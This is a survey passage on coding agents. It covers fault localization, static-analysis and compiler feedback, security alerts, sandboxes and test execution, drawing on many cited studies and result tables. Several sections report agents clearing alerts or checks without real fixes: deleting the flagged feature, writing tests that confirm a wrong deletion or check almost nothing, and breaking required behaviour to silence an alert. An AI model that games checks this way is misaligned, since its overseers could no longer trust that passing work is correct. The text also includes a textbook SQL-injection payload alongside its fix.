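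A real localizer makes mistakes, so it should help less than a perfect one. *SHERLOC* (2026) describes a localizer that passes its locations and findings to a separate repair agent. In tests of two repair agents with five models each, the resolve rate rose or stayed level in eight of the ten combinations and fell in two. The repair agents used fewer tokens on localization in all ten.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, examined where failed runs went wrong. They collected 16,758 runs by three agents using seven models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. They compared the files each agent opened, and the functions it read and edited, with those changed in the developers' fix. Each failure went into a group according to the first step at which the agent had covered less than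 half of the right files or functions. These are the results for the agent SWE-agent:

| Where the failed run went wrong | GPT-5, SWE-bench | GPT-5, PolyBench | Qwen3-Coder-480B, SWE-bench | Qwen3-Coder-480B, PolyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not open the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% | 9.1% | 28.0% |
| Opened them but did not read the right functions | 4.3% | 41.3% | 10.7% | 39.8% |
| Read the right functions but edited others | 20.9% | 8.7% | 13.4% | 11.1% |
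| Edited the right functions, but the patch failed | 68.1% | 31.2% | 66.8% | 21.1% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the last group contained 60–69% of failures for the five most capable models, both with SWE-agent and with OpenHands, another agent. This limits how much a better search tool could help. With SWE-agent, GPT-5 resolved 330 of the 500 tasks and failed about 111 after editing the right functions, so its success rate once it had found the right functions was about 75%. Another 52 failures were in the other three groups. If perfect localization gave GPT-5 the same 75% chance on those, it would resolve about 39 more tasks, a gain of about 8 percentage points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because tasks that are hard to localize may also be hard to fix.

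The 60–69% is probably too high as a measure of bad patches. An agent that edits only one of two necessary functions has covered half of them, so it is counted in the last group even though it missed a location. When Kim and colleagues raised the threshold from 50% to 70%, GPT-5's share fell from 68.1% to 55.8%. The faulty tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified must also add to the group, because a sound patch that fails one is counted the same as a bad patch.

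Localization failures make up a much larger share of failures on PolyBench than on SWE-bench. In 60% of GPT-5's failures on PolyBench, the agent never opened the right files or never read the right functions, so a search tool has much more room to help. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of multilingual repositories. Models' memorization of SWE-bench's projects could also contribute, in which case the SWE-bench figures understate how often localization fails on unfamiliar code.

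Kim and colleagues also looked at what went wrong after agents reached the right functions. Of the 914 such failures with SWE-agent on SWE-bench, 39.7% fell into the largest category, which they call coherence collapse. In these cases, the agent reaches the right code, then overwrites its progress or keeps changing course. In django-11848, which concerns two-digit years in web dates, GPT-5 found the right file and edited the right lines twice, both times with the wrong logic. Its next two edits failed because they tried to replace text it had already changed. It then abandoned that file and submitted a change to an unrelated one.

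The best evidence for this category comes from five runs in which the agent wrote exactly the developers' fix and later spoiled it. Kim and colleagues submitted the five discarded versions, and all passed the tests. About three-quarters of the category is less certain, consisting of runs in which the agent edited the right file at least three times without coming close to the developers' fix. Some of those agents may have kept developing one wrong idea rather than lost a good one.

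A final experiment suggests that some agents find the right file without recognising that it is relevant. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the developers' fix had changed, the harness told it that the file was relevant. This added no new code to the prompt, yet the resolve rate rose from 66.0% to 70.6% (p < 0.001).

An ordinary harness has no list of the right files, so Kim and colleagues also tried a version that could work in practice. It confirmed any file that at least three of the six other models had opened on the same task. The resolve rate was 69.0%, with 39 tasks gained and 24 lost, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Only about half of the files that met this rule were part of the developers' fix, so false confirmations probably caused some of the losses.

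## Static-analysis alerts as feedback

Agents often find the right functions and still write a bad patch. Static analysis can help by checking the code the model has just written. Each alert includes a rule and a line number, so the model can revise its code before submitting it. The revision may still make the code worse, because alerts are often wrong and models often follow them anyway.

### From layout to data flow

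A formatter such as Black only changes the layout of code. A linter searches for suspicious or untidy patterns, such as an unused import. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (2026) counted 1,551 rules in the documentation of several Python linters, and found that about 56% existed in only one linter and none existed in all of them. A type checker works out what kind of value each expression has and reports errors such as passing text to a function that takes a number. Rust's compiler includes a type checker, but Python programmers have to run one separately.

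Security analysers range from simple pattern matching to tracing data through a whole program. Bandit runs its checks on a Python file's syntax tree, and Semgrep matches code against rules that look much like the code they describe. CodeQL stores the program in a database and can follow a value from one function to another, but it is too slow to run after every new line of code.

This program has a security flaw called SQL injection:

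```python
 1  def find_user(db, name):
 2      query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
 3      return db.execute(query).fetchone()
 4
 5  def login(request, db):
 6      return find_user(db, request.args["name"])
```

A visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name turns the condition into `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row. The function then returns the first user in the table.

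| Tool | Likely report |
|---|---|
| Formatter | Nothing, because the layout is fine |
| Style linter | Missing documentation |
| Type checker | Nothing, because a malicious string is still a string |
| Pattern-based security analyser | Line 2 builds a database query from a variable |
| Data-flow analyser | Text from the web request on line 6 reaches the database call on line 3 |

If line 6 passed the fixed name `"admin"` instead, the pattern-based analyser would still raise its alert, now a false alarm, but the data-flow analyser would not raise one. However, the data-flow analyser relies on lists of places where untrusted data enters a program, so it misses flaws that start anywhere else.

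The usual repair is `db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))`, which makes the database treat the name purely as a value. Models sometimes apply this repair where it can't work. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Bandit flagged a function that counts the rows of a given table, and GPT-4o changed its query to `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?`. A placeholder can't stand for a table name, so the database would reject every query, and the function would print an error and return nothing. The paper nevertheless treats the problem as resolved.

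A correct repair would check the table name against a list of permitted tables and then build the query as before. Bandit would still flag that query, even though it raises no alert on the broken program.

### When the alert reaches the model

The simplest method is to wait for a full draft, run the analyser and send the model all the alerts at once. In an agent, the harness can instead run the analyser after each edit. According to Bui, OPENDEV's edit tool waits up to three seconds for the language server and adds up to 20 errors, but no warnings, to its reply. If no server is running for that language, the tool skips the check and its reply doesn't mention this, so a reply without errors doesn't prove the file has none. SWE-agent's edit command goes further and rejects edits that contain syntax errors.

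Checking code during generation catches mistakes before the model builds on them, but it can also trigger false alerts because the code is unfinished. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) therefore suppresses alerts about unknown names until the draft is complete, because their definitions may come later. *Trellis* (2026) checks an agent's edit while the model is still writing the tool call, which works only if the call gives the file and the old text before the new text. It misses about 5–10% of file changes, such as those the agent makes with a Python script.

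Constrained decoding intervenes at every token. Let $c$ be the code so far and $p(t\mid c)$ the model's probability of writing token $t$ next. Let $V(ct)$ be 1 if some valid program begins with $ct$, and 0 otherwise. The decoder then samples from

$$p'(t\mid c)=\frac{p(t\mid c)\,V(ct)}{\sum_u p(u\mid c)\,V(cu)}$$

so the model can never write a token that makes a valid program impossible. Monitor-guided decoding applies this idea to names. If `user` has only the fields `name` and `email`, the model can't write `user.age`. Type-constrained decoding also rules out code in which the types don't match.

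Both methods need access to the model's output probabilities, which rules out most closed models. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, also note that the model gets no explanation when the decoder blocks a token and can't go back to correct an earlier line that caused the problem. Checking unfinished code also requires rewriting much of the compiler, so existing systems cover only syntax or part of a language's type rules.

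### Compiler messages during and after a draft

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues use the ordinary Rust compiler to check unfinished code. Their program closes open brackets and fills gaps with placeholders that fit any type, then compiles the result. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could fix, the harness stops the model, shows it the error message and lets it start again. The method doesn't need access to the model's probabilities.

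The tests covered seven models on two kinds of task, translating C programs into Rust and using recently changed libraries. The figures below are averages over the 14 combinations of model and task.

| | No feedback | Messages after each full draft | Messages during and after drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that did not compile | 65.9% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Programs that passed the tests | 26.4% | 59.5% | 63.0% |

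Compiler messages more than doubled the share of working programs, while sending the messages earlier added only 3.5 points. In all three columns, about three-quarters of the programs that compiled also passed the tests. The messages therefore seem to have helped by getting more programs to compile, without making those that compiled more likely to be correct.

The gain from feedback may be somewhat overstated, because the model had one attempt without feedback and up to 15 or 20 with it, and because the tasks were ones where Rust compiler errors are common. But early messages had other advantages, typically arriving 3 lines after the error instead of 89 and cutting the extra running time from 283% of the baseline to 170%.

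In other experiments, a higher compile rate came with fewer correct programs. *AdaTrans* (2026), another system for translating C into Rust, solved 81.1% of its tasks, and 95.5% of its programs compiled. With some components removed, 97.8% of its programs compiled, but it solved only 69.2% of its tasks. The paper attributes this to the model making cautious local edits that satisfied the compiler but lost the intended algorithm.

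Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, sent compiler errors back to 16 models writing C. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The study measured how similar the programs were to reference solutions but didn't test whether they worked, so the gains don't show that more programs were correct.

### Compiler and analyser messages after each edit

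Few experiments isolate the effect of alerts on an agent. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a harness that shows the model a short, ranked list of language-server errors after code changes. With Claude Opus 4.5, the harness resolved 82.6% of SWE-bench Verified, 3.4 points more than the best earlier result the paper lists for that model. But the harness has several other features, and no test removed only the error messages.

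Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025) ran a better test at Meta, described in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*. They gave a Llama-based agent 123 real test failures. When an edit raised alerts, the harness showed the agent the analyser's output and prompted it to review the change. The task counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Feedback | Solved in one attempt | Solved within five attempts | Steps per attempt |
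|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% (35 tasks) | 46.3% | 6.8 |
| Static analysis | 34.1% (42) | 49.0% | 8.4 |
| Test results | 43.9% (54) | 61.0% | 12.2 |
| Both | 42.3% (52) | 58.5% | 11.8 |

With static analysis alone, the agent solved seven more tasks, but this could be chance. If a fifth of the tasks changed outcome, as happened between identical runs of Khoeurn and colleagues' database agent, the 95% interval for the gain would be about −2 to +14 percentage points. With five attempts at each task, the gain shrinks to 2.7 points.

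When the agent already had test results, adding alerts brought no gain. This is plausible because many of the errors an analyser reports, such as an undefined name, also make a test fail. However, the comparison favoured the test results, because they came from the same tests that decided success. Agents that can run good tests may therefore gain little in resolve rate from alerts. Static analysis is more useful for problems that tests rarely cover, such as security flaws.

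### Security alerts during generation

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested whether alerts lead to more secure programs. They used three models: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The models wrote single Python files and did not work as agents. The tasks came from three benchmarks:

- **RiskyPy** has 73 tasks, selected because Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution to each.
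- **SecEvalPlus** has 140 tasks whose solutions rarely trigger alerts.
- **BaxBench** contributed 84 web-server tasks, on which the most common alert contradicts the instructions.

The harness ran Semgrep each time the model finished a line, provided the code so far was valid Python. When Semgrep raised an alert, the harness deleted the flagged code and let the model continue from that point with the alert in view. Lunghi and colleagues compared two ways of showing it:

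- **Comment** has the model announce each block of code in a comment. The harness rolls back to the last announcement before the flagged line, then adds a comment that begins "I will avoid this issue" and gives Semgrep's message.
- **Steering** deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the alert to the end of the prompt. It also adds advice on how to fix the problem, which GPT-5.2 wrote in advance for each rule. The prompt tells the model to follow the advice only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same alert returns, the model starts the program again.

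They also tested three methods that revise full drafts. FDSP gives the model the analyser's report and tries several fixes. PromSec rewrites the program to reduce Bandit's alerts but never shows them to the model. Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own code without an analyser.

The security measurements did not rely on the analysers used for guidance. SecEvalPlus has security tests, BaxBench attacks the running server, and on RiskyPy, a language model judged each program. Both the judge's labels and human labels are noisy. Of 50 programs, two experts agreed with each other on 66%, and the judge agreed with one expert on 74% and with the other on 72%.

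These are the results for DeepSeek on RiskyPy:

| Method | Works and is secure | Works | Works and raises no alerts | Output tokens, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 52.5% | 96.3% | 10.0% | 1.0 |
| Comment | 45.7% | 81.3% | 22.4% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 64.4% | 82.2% | 57.1% | 1.7 |
| FDSP with Bandit | 66.2% | 77.6% | 53.9% | 9.8 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 61.6% | 71.7% | 58.4% | 8.5 |
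| PromSec | 44.7% | 77.6% | 8.2% | 24.1 |
| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 89.5% | 26.5% | 18.3 |

Steering raised the share of secure, working programs by 11.9 points, even though it broke many programs. Self-Refine did almost as well without an analyser, so the analyser mainly reduced token use here. The reduction in time was smaller, because the harness had to run Semgrep after every line. Steering took 9.6 times as long as generation without feedback, compared with 18 times for Self-Refine and 8 times for FDSP with Bandit.

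It's also unclear how much of Steering's gain came from the alerts. Comment, which showed the model the same Semgrep messages without the advice, scored below the baseline. Much of the gain may have come from the advice, although the two methods also differ in where the alert appears and how much code they delete. A version that gave the model the advice from the start, without running Semgrep, would have helped to settle this.

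No method produced a significant improvement for any combination of model and benchmark except DeepSeek on RiskyPy. Lunghi and colleagues explain the other results by arguing that guidance helps only when the analyser can detect the flaw, the alert fits the task, and the model can make the repair.

### Flaws that the analyser misses

On SecEvalPlus, 62–87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model. Semgrep and Bandit flagged only 4–6% of these insecure programs, so more than 94% would have stayed insecure even if the model had repaired every flaw the tools reported.

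On RiskyPy, the analysers flagged 80–94% of the insecure programs but also most of the secure ones, so an alert was little help in telling them apart. Of the 211 working programs DeepSeek produced without feedback, the analysers flagged 189. The judge considered about 90 of the flagged programs (48%) insecure, compared with 45% of all 211.

### Alerts that contradict the task

BaxBench requires each server to listen on 0.0.0.0, so that it accepts connections from other machines, because the tests run outside the server's container and can't reach it otherwise. A Semgrep rule warns against this address, since using it can expose a server by accident.

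In 83 cases, this alert appeared on a task where the model's original program had worked. Under Steering, the models removed the required address in 79 of them, despite the instruction to put the task first. They typically replaced it with an address that accepts connections only from the same machine. The share of DeepSeek's servers that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that attackers could exploit also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but mainly because the attacks couldn't reach the servers either, so the attack rate alone is misleading here.

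The paper's breakdown by rule understates how many programs stopped working. It labels a case "did nothing" if the original program was already secure, even if the new version no longer works. For DeepSeek, it attributes 18 broken programs to the address rule, yet 45 fewer servers worked with Steering than without it. The net benefits reported for other rules are probably overstated for the same reason.

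Models don't follow every alert. Many RiskyPy tasks require a program to fetch web addresses supplied by the user, and another Semgrep rule flags such fetches. DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53% of these cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the task before the model reads them. Filtering is safer than relying on an instruction, but it requires knowing in advance which alerts conflict.

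### Repairs that the model can't make

Some alerts require a small substitution, such as replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one. Others require restructuring. For example, a program that uses `eval` to calculate a user's formula needs a different way to read formulas, because `eval` would run any code the user typed. The table shows the percentage of cases Steering solved minus the percentage it broke.

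| Flagged code | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe XML parser | −6.1 | +3.0 | +28.3 |
| Use of `eval` | −31.6 | −33.3 | +63.6 |
| Command run through a shell | −27.8 | −4.2 | −2.2 |

Both Qwen models often removed `eval` without building a working replacement, and the larger one did no better than the smaller. DeepSeek solved 21 of its 33 `eval` cases and broke none.

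Lunghi and colleagues conclude that feedback helps most on rules with a local fix. That is doubtful for DeepSeek, whose largest gain was on a rule that requires restructuring. Qwen2.5-72B's 3.0-point gain on XML parsers is weak support, since it reflects nine solved cases and six broken ones out of 99. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) provides better support. It measured how often compiler feedback led to a program that passed all its tests. The rate was 12–15% for errors that usually need one local edit, such as a missing import, and 5–8% for undeclared variables and functions and for mismatched parameter types, which depend on code elsewhere.

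### Scoring with the same analyser

Measuring security by counting alerts would have led to a much more favourable conclusion. Lunghi and colleagues compared four analyser-guided methods (Comment, Steering and both versions of FDSP) with the baseline on RiskyPy, using all three models. The share of programs that worked and raised no alerts increased significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points, but the share that worked and was secure, according to the independent judge, increased significantly in only 2.

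The two measures can move in opposite directions. With Steering, Qwen2.5-72B's alert-free working programs rose from 19.2% to 44.3%, while its secure working programs fell from 34.7% to 30.6%. A model can remove a harmless pattern that the analyser flags and leave a real flaw that the analyser misses.

Blyth and colleagues gave GPT-4o the alerts from Bandit and Pylint, a Python linter, for up to ten rounds of revision. The share of programs with security alerts fell from more than 40% to about 13%, and the share with style alerts from more than 80% to 11%. Because the researchers used the same two tools to measure the results, these figures show that GPT-4o can clear alerts, but not how many vulnerabilities it removed. The share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 37% to 47%, and some of that gain may have come from the details of failed tests that the model also received.

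### Clearing an alert by deleting the code

Agents can also clear an alert by deleting the feature that caused it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 31 defects planted in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Many of the defects broke project rules that aren't apparent from the code, such as which parts of a program may depend on which others.

Claude Code worked on each change five times with each of three models. In one version, it reviewed the change by itself. In the other, it received alerts from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, that gave the location of each defect and the goal of the repair. A run counted as a repair only if the code compiled and the feature remained.

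| Model | Repaired without alerts | Repaired with alerts | Runs with feature removed, without alerts | Runs with feature removed, with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

Without alerts, Fable would have scored 80% if the scorer had checked only whether the defect was gone, because removed features would have counted as repairs. CodeAssure prevented most removals by warning the agent when a file added by the change had disappeared. With that warning turned off, the number of runs with removals rose to 19 for Haiku, 29 for Sonnet and 17 for Fable.

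The large gains fit the three conditions. The checker detected every planted defect, its alerts matched the projects' requirements, and the models could make most of the repairs. The gains also depended on the agent learning something new from the alerts. When the defect was evident from the code, the models repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs without alerts. When the defect broke a rule about the project's architecture, they repaired it in 5 to 19 of 45 runs without alerts and in 35 to 45 with them.

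Other checkers may not do as well as CodeAssure, which Wynter's company makes. Nine free analysis tools, run with their default settings, together detected only 8 of the 31 defects. The alerts also gave the agent both the rule and the location of each violation, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. Testing an agent with the project's written rules but no alerts would show how much of the gain requires a checker.

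## Running code and tests

An agent can run the program instead of relying on static analysis. Most agents do this through a shell, and some have a separate tool that sends code to an interpreter. In the agents that Hu and colleagues studied, writing and running scripts made up 24–34% of all actions, and running the project's existing tests made up another 12–14%.

Before editing, an agent can reproduce the bug to confirm that it exists. Doing so may also print a stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to an error. The agent can also check a single value, such as what a function returns for an unusual input. After editing, it can run the existing tests to see whether the patch broke anything, and rerun the steps that triggered the bug to check that it is gone.

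Agents often write test files that mostly print values instead of checking them, so the model has to recognise for itself when a printed value is wrong. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted the statements in test files that five models wrote in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 print statements per task and only 5 assertions, which raise an error if a condition is false.

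### Sandboxes and sessions

Harnesses usually run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a strict one in *Done, But Still Working*. The agent has few permissions, no network access and 60 seconds per command, and it can't install anything beyond the libraries supplied. Such limits can make correct code fail. In this sandbox, the developers' own fixes passed the hidden tests on only 78 of 106 tasks from seven projects. Most of the failures were tests of the requests library that need a network.

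Many harnesses also cut long output before adding it to the prompt. If the cut removes the error message, the agent has to run the command again or search a saved copy.

Tools also differ in what they keep between commands. When each command runs in a fresh process, as in mini-SWE-agent, only files persist. A persistent session, such as a Python interpreter left open, also keeps variables and loaded libraries, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the setup. But Python doesn't reload a module it has already imported, so after an edit the session may keep testing the old code until the agent reloads the module or restarts the session.

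### From calculator to test runner

In program-aided reasoning, introduced in 2022, the model turned a word problem into a short program, and an interpreter ran it to work out the answer. Self-Debugging, from 2023, sent the execution results back to the model, which could revise its program. Any available tests came with the task.

Current agents decide what to run and often write their own checks. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,745 public logs and found that every combination of agent and model ran tests. Agents averaged 8.8 test runs per task overall, ranging from 2.0 for mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 to 18.7 for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.

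### What a passing test shows

A passing test shows that the code did what the test's author expected on the inputs tried. When one model writes both the code and the test, a single misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose an issue says that long titles overflow their column, and that `shorten(title, limit)` should cut them to `limit` characters, ending in three dots. The current function returns every title unchanged. The agent takes the request to mean `limit` characters of the title, followed by three dots:

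```python
def shorten(title, limit):
    if len(title) <= limit:
        return title
    return title[:limit] + "..."

assert shorten("Annual report", 6) == "Annual..."
```

The agent's assertion fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and the existing tests pass because they use only short titles. The patch still fails the hidden test, which expects `"Ann..."`, a result that fits in six characters. Running the agent's test again would not have revealed the mistake, because its expected value came from the same misreading as the patch. A check based on the purpose of the change, such as `len(shorten(title, limit)) <= limit`, would have caught it.

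*RepoClean* (2026) reports that the model Kimi, asked to remove obsolete code from the explainshell project, deleted an interface that the project still needed. Kimi then wrote a test to confirm that the interface was gone.

A test can also be correct but incomplete. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes django-12308, where a generated test failed on the old code and passed on both the agent's patch and the developers' fix. But the test covered only part of the required behaviour, and the agent's patch failed the official tests.

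Other tests check almost nothing. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 tested an email-handling function by asserting that it returned 0 and left two messages in place. The test still passed when the benchmark replaced the whole function with `return 0`.

Yang and colleagues examined the first passing test run in each of 893 attempts by Qwen3.6-27B to measure how often the patch was wrong despite the pass. In 52% of attempts, the agent had run the test file to which the benchmark later adds its hidden tests, and 72% of those patches passed the hidden tests. The pass rate was 60% when the agent had run other project tests or only its own script. Choosing the right test file therefore helped, but more than a quarter of those patches still failed the hidden tests.

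Undetected errors do more harm in longer projects. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on extending a feature in 2 to 10 stages without feedback from the hidden tests. After failing a stage, agents passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour 22.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% after a successful stage. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

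One possible remedy is to have the agent work out inputs and expected outputs before it writes a test. In *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026), adding this step raised MiniMax-M3's resolve rate from 61% to 68% on a sample of SWE-bench Pro. The step can expose a misreading, although the same model still supplies the expected values.

### Agents that can't run the project

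CodeAgent's removal experiment provided little evidence about execution, because GPT-3.5 seldom ran code. Lin and colleagues ran a better test with three agents that do run code: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 100 from SWE-bench Verified, with and without execution. In the runs without execution, the prompt prohibited the agent from running tests or project scripts, and the project's libraries were missing. The agent could still search and read files and run simple Python commands.

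| Agent | Benchmark | Resolved without execution | Resolved with execution | Tokens saved without execution | Time saved without execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% | 48% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% | 54% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 73% | 14% | 8% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 6% | 26% | 43% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 14% | 68% | 67% |

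None of the differences in resolve rate is statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that execution is useless. Claude Code solved 15 tasks only with execution and 11 only without it, a net gain of 2 percentage points from execution (95% interval about −3 to +7). The paper's equivalence test showed a gap reliably under 5 points in only one of the six comparisons. The savings from going without execution are much clearer, at least for Claude Code, which normally attempted about nine test runs per task. Codex attempted about three and saved little.

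The ban was also imperfect, since Claude Code still attempted about 0.8 test runs per task, and roughly half of those produced a usable pass or fail. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified tasks with the harness blocking the commands. Claude Code resolved 63%, compared with 67% when it could run tests freely, a gap that could also be due to chance.

One reason for the small effect is that the agents rarely needed execution to find the faulty file. On tasks they solved both ways, Claude Code and Codex edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either version. Only about half of Claude Code's reproduction runs on these tasks produced a clue to the bug's location. Execution may contribute more in a system designed around it. *IssueExec* (2026) locates faults using records of which functions each test calls, and its localization scores fell by about 9% without those records.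 The paper did not test how removing them affects repair.

Misleading test passes are another reason. When an agent tested its patch but still failed the task, at least one test run had passed in 81% of Claude Code's cases and all of Codex's. These shares are approximate because the paper's tables give different numbers of failures (84 or 58 for Claude Code).

Memorization could also hide a benefit of execution, since a model that has memorized a fix has less need to test it. Lin and colleagues reply that execution made no difference to OpenCode either, even though Qwen2.5-Coder's training ended before SWE-bench Verified appeared. This is weak evidence, because Verified consists of older fixes that were public long before the benchmark, and OpenCode solved too few tasks to show much of an effect.

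OpenCode did best when its prompt allowed one test run, resolving 14% of the Lite tasks and 17% of the Verified tasks. The paper suggests that the limit kept test output from filling the model's limited context. But OpenCode attempted an average of 12.9 test runs per Lite task with this limit and 10.7 with no limit, so the improvement must have another cause, such as the prompt's wording or chance.

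Test results helped Maddila and colleagues' agent at Meta considerably, but that agent could run the tests that decided success. An agent on SWE-bench has to guess what the hidden tests check, which may explain why the results above seem to conflict with Meta's.

Better tests might make execution more valuable. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes an agent that writes several kinds of reproduction test and uses them to diagnose the running program. The agent resolved 59.4% of SWE-bench Pro issues, compared with 50.5% for mini-SWE-agent, and its average cost per issue was $0.64 rather than $0.52. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain was only 2.0 percentage points and the cost nearly doubled, from $0.23 to $0.43. The two agents differ in more than their tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of execution.

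### Agents told to write more or fewer tests

Chen and colleagues tested a narrower change. They ran mini-SWE-agent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with prompts that either asked for a new test file or told the model not to write one. The agents could still run existing tests and short inline checks.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the model started or stopped writing test files as told | Tasks solved, before and after | Input tokens |
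|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 466 | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 184 | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 340 | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 373 | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

For GPT-5.2, the extra tests raised costs but not the number of tasks solved. It solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved before, as one might expect from chance alone.

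The instruction to write no test files may have done slight harm. Together, Kimi and DeepSeek solved 22 fewer tasks in 1,000 attempts, a loss of 2.2 points (95% interval from a loss of about 5 to a gain of about 0.6). Neither model's loss is significant on its own. Kimi's input tokens per solved task fell from 1.05 million to 0.56 million. Each prompt had only one run per task, and for some models the old and new runs used slightly different versions of the harness.

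### Work after the tests pass

Agents often keep working when they already have a good patch. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B, using mini-SWE-agent, ran 18 more commands after its first passing test run. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those attempts, and in at least 80% of the attempts the model then submitted the patch it already had.

The extra work after the first pass was more useful in SWE-agent, where it accounted for 66% of the cost. It fixed 24 failing patches and broke 3 correct ones.

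The researchers had recorded every intermediate patch, so they could calculate the effect of stopping the agent earlier. Stopping once the tests had passed twice on the same patch would have saved 23% of the cost in mini-SWE-agent and lowered the resolve rate by 1.0 point. In SWE-agent, it would have saved 54% of the cost and lowered the resolve rate by 2.8 points. Neither result rules out a loss of more than 2 points.

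Asking Qwen3.6-27B after its first passing test run whether it was finished didn't work. It chose to submit in only 6–7% of 439 cases, and when it chose to continue, its patch was already correct 61–72% of the time.

### Why agents repeat tests and scripts

Hu and colleagues looked for waste in 1,200 runs on SWE-bench Verified, 300 each by Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and by mini-SWE-agent with three models. They counted a test run as repeated if the agent ran the same test again before changing its patch. This happened on 49.67–83.00% of tasks, depending on the agent, and took up to 5.39% of the cost. They found three common causes:

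- **The agent doesn't know how the project runs its tests.** On django-13158, Claude Code failed eight times with Django's usual test command. It then found the project's own test program, `runtests.py`, and all 31 tests passed.
- **The output doesn't show what went wrong.** On sympy-13878, MiniMax-M3 ran one test eight times, filtering the output differently each time. The cause was an incompatibility with the installed version of Python, which the agent discovered only when it set its patch aside and ran the test again.
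- **The agent can't decide what to do.** On django-11141, a correct fix made an old test fail, because the test checked behaviour that the issue wanted to remove. Sonnet 4.6, running in mini-SWE-agent, recognised this but wasn't sure whether it was allowed to change the test. It ran one group of tests 22 times and another test 18 times, then used up its steps and failed the task.

Agents also rewrite scripts that they have already written. Hu and colleagues compared scripts of at least five lines. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of lines in two scripts, they counted the second as a near-copy when

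$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\ge 0.6$$

Two 20-line scripts, for example, count as near-copies if they share at least 15 lines. Near-copies appeared on 20.67% of Claude Code's tasks and on 51.33–68.00% of mini-SWE-agent's. They accounted for about 1% of the cost in Claude Code and 8–10% in mini-SWE-agent.

Most of the inline near-copies were probes, which disappear once they have run. On django-13158, Claude Code wrote four inline scripts that shared 21 lines of setup and differed in only a few other lines. A persistent session could have kept much of that setup. Scripts saved as files remain, but the model may lose track of them in a long history, and editing them through a shell is awkward. On matplotlib-24627, MiniMax-M3 wrote `patch.py`, `patch2.py` and `patch3.py`, which differed only in the text they replaced. Claude Code has an editing tool and a built-in instruction to avoid creating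 files, so it rarely saves near-copies like these.

### Seven written instructions

Hu and colleagues then wrote seven instructions, which they added to each agent's prompt. In shortened form:

1. Before reading a file, say what you expect to find.
2. Reuse text that is already in the conversation.
3. Make small edits instead of rewriting whole files.
4. Find out how the project runs its tests.
5. Save test output and search it instead of running the test again.
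6. Save useful scripts and revise them instead of making numbered copies.
7. If repeated actions reveal nothing new, try something different. If only the checking is stuck, submit the best patch so far.

These were tested on the same tasks as CodeGraph, and robustness was judged the same way. An asterisk marks a robust change in cost or resolve rate.

| Agent and model | Benchmark | Cost | Resolve rate, points | Repeated tests | Near-copied scripts |
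|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Verified | −13.94%* | −1.50* | −5% | −55% |
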